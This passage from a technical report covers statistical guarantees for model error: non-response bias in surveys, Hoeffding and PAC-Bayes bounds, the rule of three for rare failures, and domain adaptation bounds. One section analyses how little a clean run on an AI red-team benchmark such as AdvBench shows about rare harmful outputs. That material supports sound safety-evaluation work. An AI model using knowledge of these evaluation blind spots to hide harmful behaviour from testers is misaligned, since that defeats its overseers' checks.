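Weighting explains only part of the difference. The Facebook survey didn't weight on education, and its weighted sample underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points. But Household Pulse weighted on education and race and was still off by more than 10 points. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only the Facebook survey's variables, the result overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey. They suspect that the two big surveys reached too few rural people and had the wrong political mix, but neither survey asked about party.

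Random invitations help even if many people refuse. If a survey invites 2,000 people at random and half of them answer, the respondents select themselves from a group of 2,000 instead of from the whole country, so the relevant $f$ is one half. A correlation of 0.005 within that group adds almost no error.

Small surveys are not reliably accurate either. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two missed the benchmark. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. Of these, 29 differed significantly from the official rates, and the median error across all 34 was 9.8 percentage points.

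The 2024 version of the election study is a good test of demographic matching. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, analyzed the study's 60,000 respondents. The survey's organizers drew adults from a large government survey and replaced each with the most similar person in an online panel, judged by traits such as gender and race. The resulting sample still underestimated Trump's share in every state. Across all respondents, $\rho$ averaged −0.0044, close to its value in 2016. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were 0.037% of the state's voters, so they were only about as informative as a random sample of 19. Wyoming's 88 respondents were as informative as a random sample of 17, because the fraction sampled there was similar.

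These figures use one average correlation for all states and include respondents who didn't expect to vote, which exaggerates the shortfall. Among likely voters, Chooi found a correlation of −0.0030. Even if all 4,222 Texas respondents had been likely voters, that correlation would reduce them to an effective sample of only about 41. Fixing this with more interviews would be expensive. Chooi calculates that Pennsylvania would need about 130,000 respondents, rather than the study's 2,503, for an effective sample of 1,000.

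### Why matching cannot certify the rest

Nobody can compute $\rho$ from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample has $R_i = 1$ and a correlation requires $R_i to vary$. If someone could, the identity would give the exact error, and therefore the population mean, without any information about the people left out.

Suppose a hospital network has 100,000 films and tests a classifier on 2,000 of them, finding 80 mistakes. If the classifier also errs on 4% of the other 98,000 films, $\rho$ is zero. If it errs on 10% of them, $\rho$ is −0.028, and the 2,000 films estimate the overall error rate only about as accurately as 26 random ones would. The test set is identical in both cases. In *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, a review of methods for such data, Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) conclude that identifying $\rho$ requires further information or assumptions.

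The identity also shows what matching achieves. Let $x$ stand for the matched characteristics, let $m(x)$ be the average of $y$ among everyone in the population with those characteristics, and let $e = y - m(x)$ be what is left over. If the sample has exactly the population's mix of $x$, the averages of $m(x)$ agree, and all the error comes from $e$:

$$\bar y_n - \bar y_N = \rho_{R,e} \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_e$$

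Matching helps if the characteristics predict $y$ well, since $\sigma_e$ is then small. It also helps if people with the same characteristics are equally likely to respond whatever their $y$, since $\rho_{R,e}$ is then close to zero. But if Trump's supporters are less willing to take surveys than other Texan women of the same age, race and education, the sample will agree with the census on every matched characteristic and still give a wrong estimate of Trump's share. Reweighting the data on $x$ also assumes that the part of $y$ that $x$ doesn't predict is unrelated to who responds.

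Bradley and colleagues argue that a survey with a clear bias on one variable isn't a representative sample, so anyone using it to estimate another variable must give a separate reason to trust that estimate.

Outside information can help correct for selection bias. Chooi adjusted the 2024 estimates using the average correlation from 2016, which reduced the typical error in Trump's share from 13 points to 5. The correction worked because the bias had changed little in eight years, which nobody could have confirmed before the votes were counted.

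### The survey teams' reply

In *Big data, big problems* (2021), Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who helped run the Facebook survey, respond to an early version of the vaccination paper. They agree that their survey overestimated vaccination, but deny that any one number is enough to judge whether a survey is fit for every purpose. They designed theirs to detect local changes quickly, which requires many responses and can tolerate a steady bias.

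The paper gives the example of ranking the states by vaccination rate, which a government might do to decide where to send help. A random sample of twenty people can't rank fifty states, but by early May 2021 the survey's ranking agreed well with the CDC's (a rank correlation of 0.8). In the summer, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states as well as the survey did.

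They also show that $\rho$ can rise while everyone's willingness to respond stays the same. In their model, the population has two equal groups, and people in the second are half as likely to be vaccinated as those in the first and a quarter as likely to respond. When 20% of the first group is vaccinated, the true overall rate is 15% and the survey shows 18%. When 80% of it is vaccinated, the true rate is 60% and the survey shows 72%. The error grows from 3 points to 12, and $\rho$ nearly triples. A rising $\rho$ therefore doesn't prove that a survey is getting worse at recruiting people.

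Their last objection is that false answers can produce a large $\rho$ even when the selection is unbiased. This would happen if an intimidating interviewer got everyone in a perfectly random sample to claim to be vaccinated. Bradley and colleagues accept that their $\rho$ includes such errors and treat it as an index of total error. The three surveys worded the question differently, which might account for some of the gap between them.

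Later work supports the point that a biased sample's usefulness depends on its purpose. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found that the survey's 25,000 weekly responses in India estimated the vaccination rate about as accurately as 2 random responses would. A telephone survey of 2,700 people, based on random sampling, did little better, with an effective sample size of 9. The survey estimated differences much more accurately than levels, because subtracting two estimates with similar biases removes most of the bias. According to the paper's 2023 preprint, the American responses were worth about 15 random ones for the vaccination rate, but 10,113 for its change from week to week and 1,999 for the gap between men and women.

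I think the reply is right about rankings and differences, and Meng had already written that data can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another. The size of a trend is harder to track. In the two-group model, the true rate rises by 45 points but the survey's estimate rises by 54, and Bradley and colleagues found that both big surveys exaggerated the real rise. A certificate is also a claim about a level, such as an error rate of at most 7%, and these surveys got levels wrong.

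### Test sets as surveys

Machine-learning researchers already know this work. For example, *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), a paper on image data sets, cites Meng. The following application to a classifier's test error is this report's own.

Fix a classifier $h$, take all $N$ cases it will handle as the population, and replace $y_i$ with the loss $\ell_i = \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$. Now $R_i$ is 1 if case $i$ is in the test set, and the identity becomes

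$$\text{test error} - \text{true error} = \rho_{R,\ell} \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_\ell$$

Here $\rho_{R,\ell}$ is the correlation between being in the test set and being a case the classifier gets wrong. It can easily be negative. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) describes test sets that include only patients for whom a doctor ordered a laboratory test, because the correct answer is known only for them. A model may do better on these patients because it saw more of them in training, and its test results will then overstate its performance on everyone else.

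Suppose a network takes 200,000 films, 2,000 of them are in the test set, and the classifier errs on 4% of those. If $\rho_{R,\ell}$ is −0.005, the true error rate is 5.1%. A correlation this small means that the test set contains 0.79% of the films the classifier gets wrong and 1.01% of those it gets right. The usual margin of error is 0.9 points, which puts the upper limit at 4.9%, just below the true rate. At the same correlation and true error rate, testing 200,000 films out of 20 million would still give 4%, but with a margin of only 0.09 points.

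The survey teams' point about differences also applies to test sets. If a test set is too easy and understates two classifiers' error rates to the same degree, it can still show which classifier is better.

The population in the identity has to contain the test cases. None of the company's films come from hospital C, so for hospital C alone $f$ is zero and the identity is undefined. Applying it to the films of all three hospitals together would give the error in the estimate of their combined average, which could be small even if the model's error rate at C is high.

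The identity still holds when the company trained the classifier on the same sample, but $\rho_{R,\ell}$ no longer measures selection bias alone. Training picks a classifier because it does well on the sample, so the losses depend on which films the sample contains. Suppose a classifier memorizes 10,000 films drawn at random from 100,000. It makes no mistakes on those and errs on 10% of the rest, for a true error rate of 9%. The correlation is then −0.10, whereas random selection would typically produce a magnitude of about 0.003 for losses fixed in advance. Because the films were drawn at random, the whole gap between the sample error rate and the true one comes from memorization.

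## What a representative sample guarantees when nothing changes

Suppose hospital C tests the classifier on a random sample of 10,000 of its own chest X-rays, none of which were used in training, and next year's X-rays come from the same distribution as this year's. Representative data are most useful under these conditions.

### A fresh test sample

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of $n$ independent losses, each between 0 and 1, is likely to fall from its expected value. If $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$ is the classifier's error rate in the sample and $\mathrm{err}_Q(h)$ its true error rate at hospital C, then

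$$\Pr\big[\,|\mathrm{err}_S(h) - \mathrm{err}_Q(h)| \ge t\,\big] \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $t$ gives $\sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$, which is 0.0136 for 10,000 films. If the classifier makes 400 mistakes on those films, the hospital can estimate the classifier's error rate as 4%, plus or minus 1.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

To prove the bound, let $D$ be the sum of the $n$ deviations from the expected loss. For any $s > 0$, the chance that $D$ reaches $nt$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[e^{sD}]/e^{snt}$, because a positive quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. The losses are independent, so the expectation is a product of $n$ factors, and each factor is at most $e^{s^2/8}$ because each loss lies between 0 and 1. The chance is therefore at most $e^{ns^2/8 - snt}$. This expression is smallest at $s =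 4t$, where it equals $e^{-2nt^2}$. The same argument bounds deviations in the other direction, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

This argument holds for any disease, any size of hospital and any classifier, whatever its inner workings. The inequality allows for the worst case, in which half the predictions are wrong and chance variation is largest. The usual formula for a proportion uses the observed error rate of 4% and gives a margin of only 0.4 points. With either formula, halving the margin takes four times as many films.

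A certificate needs only an upper limit on the error rate, so we can assign the whole 5% risk to that limit, which reduces the margin to $\sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$. The margin is 2.7 points for the company's 2,000 test films, so 80 mistakes (4%) support an upper limit of 6.7% at hospitals A and B.

Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful when failures are rare. Suppose the classifier makes no mistakes at all in $n$ films. If its true error rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

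$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model makes no mistakes on $n$ representative films, the rule of three puts its error rate below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 10,000 films, that limit is 0.03%, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit of 1.2%. A single mistake raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

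### Why training data support a weaker guarantee

Both calculations require a classifier that was fixed before the sample was drawn, so they don't apply to the films it was trained on. If 1,000 rules label films by tossing a coin, each has a true error rate of 50%. But the best of them on the same 100 films will typically make only about 34 mistakes, entirely because it was selected for its results on those films.

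The remedy is a bound that holds for every rule in the hypothesis class at once, and therefore for whichever rule training picks. If the class has $N$ rules, the chance that at least one of them has a sample error more than $t$ below its true error is at most the sum of the $N$ separate chances, $Ne^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to a chosen risk $\delta$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

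$$\mathrm{err}_P(h) \le \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \quad \text{for all } h \in H$$

This is a uniform convergence bound, which guarantees that a random sample is $\varepsilon$-representative with high probability. For small classes, it widens the margin only a little. If the company had tried 20 finished versions of its classifier on the 2,000 test films and sold the best, the margin would be 3.9 points instead of 2.7.

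A neural network with a million weights, each stored in 16 bits, has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so $\ln N$ is about 11 million. With 10,000 training films, the bound guarantees only that the true error rate exceeds the training error rate by at most 2,350 percentage points. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning it is true but rules nothing out. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take 2.2 billion films.

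Theorists have better measures of a class's size than a count of its settings. One is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. But in 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that better measures of size don't remove the difficulty. They gave training images random labels, and standard networks still learned to fit them. With ten possible labels, a network that fits random labels has a training error of zero and a true error of 90%. A bound that holds for the whole class and for any labels must allow for a gap that large, even when the labels are correct and the network does well on new images.

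### Bounds for language models

Newer bounds treat the rules in the class unequally. Before seeing the data, the theorist gives each rule $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and divides the risk $\delta$ among the rules in proportion. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, use this version:

$$\mathrm{err}_P(h) \le \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

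Here $\Delta$ is the range of the loss. The bound reduces to the one-sided Hoeffding bound if one rule has all the weight, and to the uniform bound above if $N$ rules share it equally. The improvement comes from giving more weight to rules with short descriptions. A model that takes $C$ bits to write down gets a weight of roughly $2^{-C}$, so $\ln(1/P(h))$ is about $0.69C$. With 10,000 films, a margin of 5 points allows a description of at most 68 bits, or about eight typed characters. Language models train on far more data, so their descriptions can be longer.

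Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, including some with over 800 million parameters. They trained each network from scratch but let its weights change only along a small, partly random set of directions, so that a few numbers specify the result. Neighboring words depend on one another, so they treated whole documents as the independent examples. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct one. This loss has no upper limit, so they capped it by mixing a small share of uniform guessing into the predictions.

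*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) reports that these bounds become vacuous at around a billion parameters and that the compressed models they cover write poor text. The paper uses martingales, a tool for sequences in which each term can depend on earlier ones, to count every token as data instead of every document. With this method and milder compression, it reaches non-vacuous bounds for LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that people used in practice.

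"Non-vacuous" is a low standard, since it only means better than guessing uniformly among all tokens. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits per token for the small version of GPT-2, where uniform guessing gives 15.62 and the model's measured loss is 7.37. In terms of probability, the model typically gives the correct token a 1 in 165 chance, while the bound guarantees only 1 in 29,000 and guessing gives 1 in 50,000. Reducing the calibration data from 200,000 to 32,000 raises GPT-2's bound to 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing. The larger Gemma-2B has a better bound, 13.60 bits against 17.97 for guessing.

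Other recent papers work with easier targets. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) derives bounds through surrogate models that are easier to certify, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses models trained on tasks with checkable answers. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) keeps the model's weights fixed and bounds the error from choosing a prompt. The set of possible prompts is much smaller than the set of possible weights, but it is still large. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{20}$ prompts of 20 tokens, and with 100 examples the uniform bound has a margin of 105 points. The paper therefore uses priors that favor some prompts over others.

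Bounds from training data help explain why large models do more than memorize, but a fresh sample is far better for a certificate. If the loss is capped at 20 bits, Hoeffding's inequality alone bounds a language model's average loss at no more than a quarter of a bit above the average measured on 10,000 new documents.

### Failures too rare to test for

By the rule of three, a tester needs about three million cases without a failure to show that the failure happens in fewer than one case in a million.

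*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA Langley Research Center, 1993) applies this to software that controls aircraft or nuclear reactors. The strictest requirements allowed a failure probability of about $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission, or one failure in $10^{10}$ hours. At that rate, testing a single copy would take 1,141,550 years on average to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

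They also examined two shortcuts. The first is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. The second shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Experiments on less reliable software can show that failures aren't independent, but confirming independence at the required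 level would take as much testing as measuring the reliability directly.

The difficulty depends on how many inputs a system receives, not how long it runs. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight controllers receive ten or more inputs a second. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, although another part of the standard says that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

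Self-driving cars raise the same problem. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. An 80% chance of showing a true 20% improvement would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the fleet would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

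Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, which is strong evidence about serious crashes. But the figure combines deaths with serious injuries, so it can't be compared with the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the driver doesn't change, while Waymo approves new software releases over time. And Waymo accumulated the miles by operating the service, so they came too late to justify starting it, as Kalra and Paddock had warned.

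A contributor to the online discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would build such a car without reasons to think it safe, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to existing confidence. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car causes one death per billion miles, and give the other 10% to a rate of one per 50 million. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be about 98% sure of the lower rate. The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the initial 90%, which someone has to justify by other means.

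### What a clean safety benchmark shows

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar reasoning to tests that try to make an AI model produce harmful output. Suppose a benchmark contains $n$ independent prompts and the model responds safely to all of them. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model's harm rate per prompt is some elevated value $p$ and that it is an acceptable $p/2$. The clean result multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

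$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n \approx e^{-np/2}$$

The table applies this to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

| Elevated harm rate | Chance that a model with this rate passes all 520 prompts | Factor by which a clean result cuts the odds of this rate | Prompts needed to halve the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 | 138 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 1.30 | 1,386 |
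| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 1.03 | 13,862 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 1.003 | 138,629 |

If a model produces no harmful responses on AdvBench, the rule of three puts its harm rate below 1 in 174. The result is therefore good evidence against a rate of 1 in 100 but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000.

Any limit on the number of prompts sets a harm rate $p$ below which a clean benchmark cannot halve the odds that the true rate is $p$ rather than the acceptable rate of $p/2$. With at most 100,000 prompts, that boundary is $\ln 2/(100{,}000 \times 0.5)$, or about 1 in 72,000. It depends on the prompt limit, on the choice of that acceptable rate, and on how large a shift in the odds counts as informative. Requiring a tenfold shift raises it to about 1 in 22,000.

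Two of Kaur's other statements need qualifying. The introduction says existing benchmarks are three orders of magnitude too small for rare harms. At a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, the paper's own figures for the sample sizes needed to shift the odds imply that the largest benchmark it reviews, with 2,100 prompts, is between 66 and 439 times too small. Kaur also writes that at a harm rate of 1 in 100, seeing no failures on 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as seeing one. That comparison is easy to misread because both results favor the safer hypothesis at this rate. A model with the elevated rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even one failure is fewer than expected. For a benchmark of this size, one failure counts against the model only if the elevated rate is below about 0.27%.

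Real benchmarks also carry less information than their size suggests, because many prompts are variations on the same template. With 25 variations per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and a similar benchmark resemble one another more than three times as closely as they resemble 9,089 real user queries. Those queries come from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. However many prompts a benchmark has, it also doesn't cover behavior that is rare in tests but common in use.

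More skillful testing can help when running additional prompts would not. Suppose a team of attackers would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the team fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold, about the same reduction as 4,400 clean prompts would give for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team would succeed 85% of the time even against an acceptable model, one failure reduces the odds by only a third. To use such a result, a laboratory must estimate both success rates, for example by testing the team on a model the laboratory knows is dangerous.

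### Averages and small groups

An overall error rate can improve while a small group's gets worse. Suppose 100 of hospital C's 10,000 test films show patients with pacemakers, and the classifier gets 60 of them wrong. It also makes 340 mistakes on the other 9,900 films. Its overall error rate is 4%, with a rate of 60% on the pacemaker films and 3.4% on the rest. If a new version made 90 mistakes on the pacemaker films and 300 on the rest, the overall error rate would fall to 3.9%, but the rate for patients with pacemakers would rise to 90%.

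The hospital's overall error ceiling of 5.2% doesn't guarantee a low error rate for pacemaker patients, whose films make up 1% of the total. The overall ceiling would have to be 0.1% to guarantee an error rate of at most 10% on their films. The hospital can estimate their error rate directly, but it has only 100 of their test films, so Hoeffding's margin is 13.6 points instead of 1.4. If it checks 100 groups of this size and wants all the margins to hold at once, it has to add up the risks that each one fails, which is also what makes uniform bounds loose, and each margin widens to about 20 points. A 1.4-point margin for pacemaker patients alone would require 10,000 of their films, so the hospital would have to either draw about a million films at random or seek out pacemaker patients' films specifically.

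Someone also has to know that the group matters. If nobody recorded which patients have pacemakers, the 60 mistakes on their films can't be distinguished from the rest of the 400. Their effect would become visible if hospital C opened a heart clinic and the share of pacemaker films rose from 1% to 10%. The overall error rate would then be 9.1%, well above the 5.2% ceiling that the original sample supported, even though the classifier would treat each kind of patient exactly as before.

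## Error bounds when the distribution changes

When hospital C opened its heart clinic, we could calculate that the error rate would rise from 4% to 9.1%, but only because we knew the classifier's error rate on each kind of patient. Usually nobody knows those rates in advance. Suppose instead that the company has films with labels from hospitals A and B, and thousands of films without labels from hospital C. Researchers call this setting unsupervised domain adaptation. The best-known theorem about it limits the classifier's error at hospital C to its error at A and B plus two terms that depend on how the hospitals differ.

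### The domain adaptation bound

The theorem comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers tasks with two possible labels, and it starts from how often two rules $h$ and $h'$ disagree on a random input:

$$\mathrm{dis}_P(h,h') = \Pr_{x \sim P}[h(x) \ne h'(x)]$$

The HΔH-divergence between $P$ and $Q$ is twice the largest difference that any pair of rules in the hypothesis class $H$ shows between the two distributions:

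$$d(P,Q) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in H} |\mathrm{dis}_P(h,h') - \mathrm{dis}_Q(h,h')|$$

The name refers to HΔH, which contains, for each pair of rules in $H$, the set of inputs on which they disagree. The divergence is 0 if every pair disagrees as often at hospital C as at A and B, and its maximum is 2.

The joint error is the smallest sum of the two error rates that any single rule achieves:

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in H}\,[\mathrm{err}_P(h) + \mathrm{err}_Q(h)]$$

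For every rule $h$ in the class, the theorem then gives

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \le \mathrm{err}_P(h) + \tfrac12 d(P,Q) + \lambda$$

The proof takes three steps. Let $h^*$ be the rule that achieves the joint error. If $h$ is wrong about a film, then either $h^*$ is also wrong about it or the two rules disagree, so

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \le \mathrm{err}_Q(h^*) + \mathrm{dis}_Q(h,h^*)$$

By the definition of the divergence, $h$ and $h^*$ can't disagree much more often under $Q$ than under $P$:

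$$\mathrm{dis}_Q(h,h^*) \le \mathrm{dis}_P(h,h^*) + \tfrac12 d(P,Q)$$

Finally, when two rules disagree about a film, at least one of them is wrong, which gives

$$\mathrm{dis}_P(h,h^*) \le \mathrm{err}_P(h) + \mathrm{err}_P(h^*)$$

Substituting each line into the one before leaves $\mathrm{err}_P(h)$, half the divergence, and the two errors of $h^*$, which add up to $\lambda$. The first and last steps both use the triangle inequality.

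Suppose the classifier's 4% error rate at A and B is the lowest in its class, half the divergence is 10%, and the best compromise rule errs on 4.5% of films at A and B and 5.5% at C. Then $\lambda$ is 4.5 + 5.5 = 10%, and the classifier errs on at most 4 + 10 + 10 = 24% of hospital C's films.

The bound is loose even when the distribution doesn't change. If $P$ and $Q$ are identical, the divergence is 0 and the best compromise rule is the classifier itself, so $\lambda$ is 8% and the bound is 12%, three times the true error rate.

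The theorem doesn't assume covariate shift. If radiologists at hospital C label some films differently, the disagreement shows up in $\lambda$. The class of rules determines how much of a shift shows up in $\lambda$ and how much in the divergence. If the class contains only "always pneumonia" and "never pneumonia", the two rules disagree on every film, so the divergence between any two hospitals is 0. If pneumonia then appears in 5% of films at A and B and 20% at C, the whole change shows up in $\lambda$, which is 25%. If the class contains all possible rules, the divergence reflects any difference between the inputs, including differences unrelated to disease.

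### Estimating the divergence

The divergence depends only on inputs, so hospital C can estimate it from unlabeled films. Take equal numbers of films from the two sides and train a second classifier, a discriminator, to tell which side each film came from. If the best discriminator is right about a fraction $a$ of the films, then

$$\tfrac12 d = 2a - 1$$

A discriminator that does no better than guessing gives 0%, one that is right 55% of the time gives 10%, and a perfect one gives 100%. For the HΔH-divergence, each discriminator in the search uses two rules from $H$ and marks a film as coming from hospital C either when the rules disagree on it or when they agree.

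A finite sample adds a margin. With $m$ unlabeled films from each side, a class of VC dimension $v$ and an estimated divergence $\hat d$, Ben-David and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every rule in the class,

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \le \mathrm{err}_P(h) + \tfrac12 \hat d + 4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \lambda$$

The company would still have to estimate $\mathrm{err}_P(h)$ from labeled test films, with the usual margin. The square-root term adds a much larger margin. A linear classifier with 1,600 inputs has a VC dimension of 1,601, so with 10,000 films from each side and 95% confidence, the term is 712 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 420 million films from each side. Even for rules that compare a single number with a cutoff, which have a VC dimension of 1, the term is 19 points with 10,000 films from each side.

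Finding the best discriminator is also computationally intractable for most useful classes, so people use whichever one their training method finds. A better one may exist, so the result is a lower bound on the divergence, while the theorem requires an upper bound. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this in their experiments.

The divergence can also be large for harmless reasons. Suppose hospital C's scanner prints a logo in the corner of each film, and some pair of rules in the class disagrees on exactly the films with the logo. The discriminator is then perfect and the bound exceeds 100%, even if the company's classifier ignores that corner, because the divergence covers every pair of rules in the class, including rules nobody would use.

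The estimate works better as a guide to which training data will transfer. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of other products, including books and DVDs, and tested them on reviews of clothing. The more easily a discriminator could separate a product's reviews from the clothing reviews, the more errors the classifier trained on that product made. The estimates were still useless as error limits, because the estimated distance alone was well above 1/2 for books and DVDs. The paper also gives a related formula for mixing a little labeled deployment data with a lot of labeled training data. For values close to those in the experiments, the best mix by this formula ignores the training data altogether once there are about 3,130 labeled deployment examples, however many training examples are available.

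### Why the joint error needs deployment labels

The company can estimate the first term of the bound from its own labeled films, and hospital C's unlabeled films provide at least partial information about the second. The joint error includes $\mathrm{err}_Q(h^*)$, the error rate of the rule $h^*$ at hospital C, which depends on the correct labels there.

Labeled films from A and B can show that $\lambda$ is large, but not that it is small. If every rule in the class errs on at least 4% of those films, then $\lambda$ is at least 4%. But in the example above, different correct labels at hospital C could raise $\lambda$ from 10% to 60%, and the bound from 24% to 74%, without changing any film or label the company has.

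If hospital C labels 2,000 of its films to estimate $\lambda$, it can use them as an ordinary test sample and no longer needs the bound. Eighty mistakes would again give an upper limit of 6.7%, far better than 24%. Ben-David and colleagues likewise note that with enough labeled target reviews to estimate $\lambda$ accurately, they would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. They left $\lambda$ out of their calculations because they considered it negligible for this task. That is plausible, because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for any product, but this reason comes from knowledge of English, not from the unlabeled reviews.

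Other published bounds have the same weakness. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) reviewed 25 of them in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*. Twenty-two contain a term that can't be estimated without deployment labels, usually $\lambda$ or a variant of it, and none of the 25 original papers calculated the value of its whole bound. The other three avoid such a term, but two of them do so only by assuming that covariate shift holds and that every kind of deployment input also occurs in training. Breitholtz and Johansson note that no statistical test can verify covariate shift. They also explain that an upper limit on $\lambda$ is hard to get because it would require finding a rule with a guaranteed low error on the deployment distribution, which is the original problem.

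They then calculated four error bounds for neural networks on chest X-rays, in conditions chosen to be favorable. The training data combined the CheXpert collection with a fifth of the NIH films, and the deployment data were the remaining 89,696 NIH films. This mixture ensured that the training and deployment distributions overlapped, and the researchers treated the covariate shift assumption as satisfied by design. In their standard form, all four bounds exceeded 100%. Some fell below 100% when the researchers used part of the training data to choose the initial weighting of the possible networks. The tightest bound included a term that cannot be observed without deployment labels, so the researchers used those labels to calculate it. A bound that reweights the training films was nearly as tight without them. The bounds apply to a network drawn at random from a distribution over networks,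 whereas a hospital would buy one particular network.

The 2010 bound is a correct theorem, but it is not a certificate in the sense used here, because it depends on a value for $\lambda$ that nobody can check before labeling the deployment data.

### A tighter bound that keeps the joint error

Later work has tightened the other terms. One improvement measures the divergence using only pairs of rules that include the classifier under examination, here the company's, instead of all pairs. The logo on hospital C's films then matters less.

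Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the training-error term as well. The method trains $h$ to meet a different condition. For every rule $f$ in the class, $h$ should disagree with $f$ on the deployment inputs no more often than $f$ errs in training, apart from a small excess $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathrm{dis}_Q(h,f) \le \mathrm{err}_P(f) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } f \in H$$

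Checking this takes labeled training films and unlabeled deployment films. Applying it to the best compromise rule $h^*$ gives

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \le \mathrm{dis}_Q(h,h^*) + \mathrm{err}_Q(h^*) \le \mathrm{err}_P(h^*) + \varepsilon + \mathrm{err}_Q(h^*) = \lambda + \varepsilon$$

Standard methods can find a rule that meets the condition when $P$ and $Q$ have the same inputs. If the inputs differ, $\varepsilon$ grows by at most the one-classifier divergence. In the X-ray example, the bound falls from 24% to about 20%, assuming this divergence also contributes 10%. With no shift, the bound falls from 12% to 8%.

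The joint error remains. Stavropoulos states that it is unavoidable in the worst case and generally impossible to estimate without deployment labels.

### The impossibility theorems

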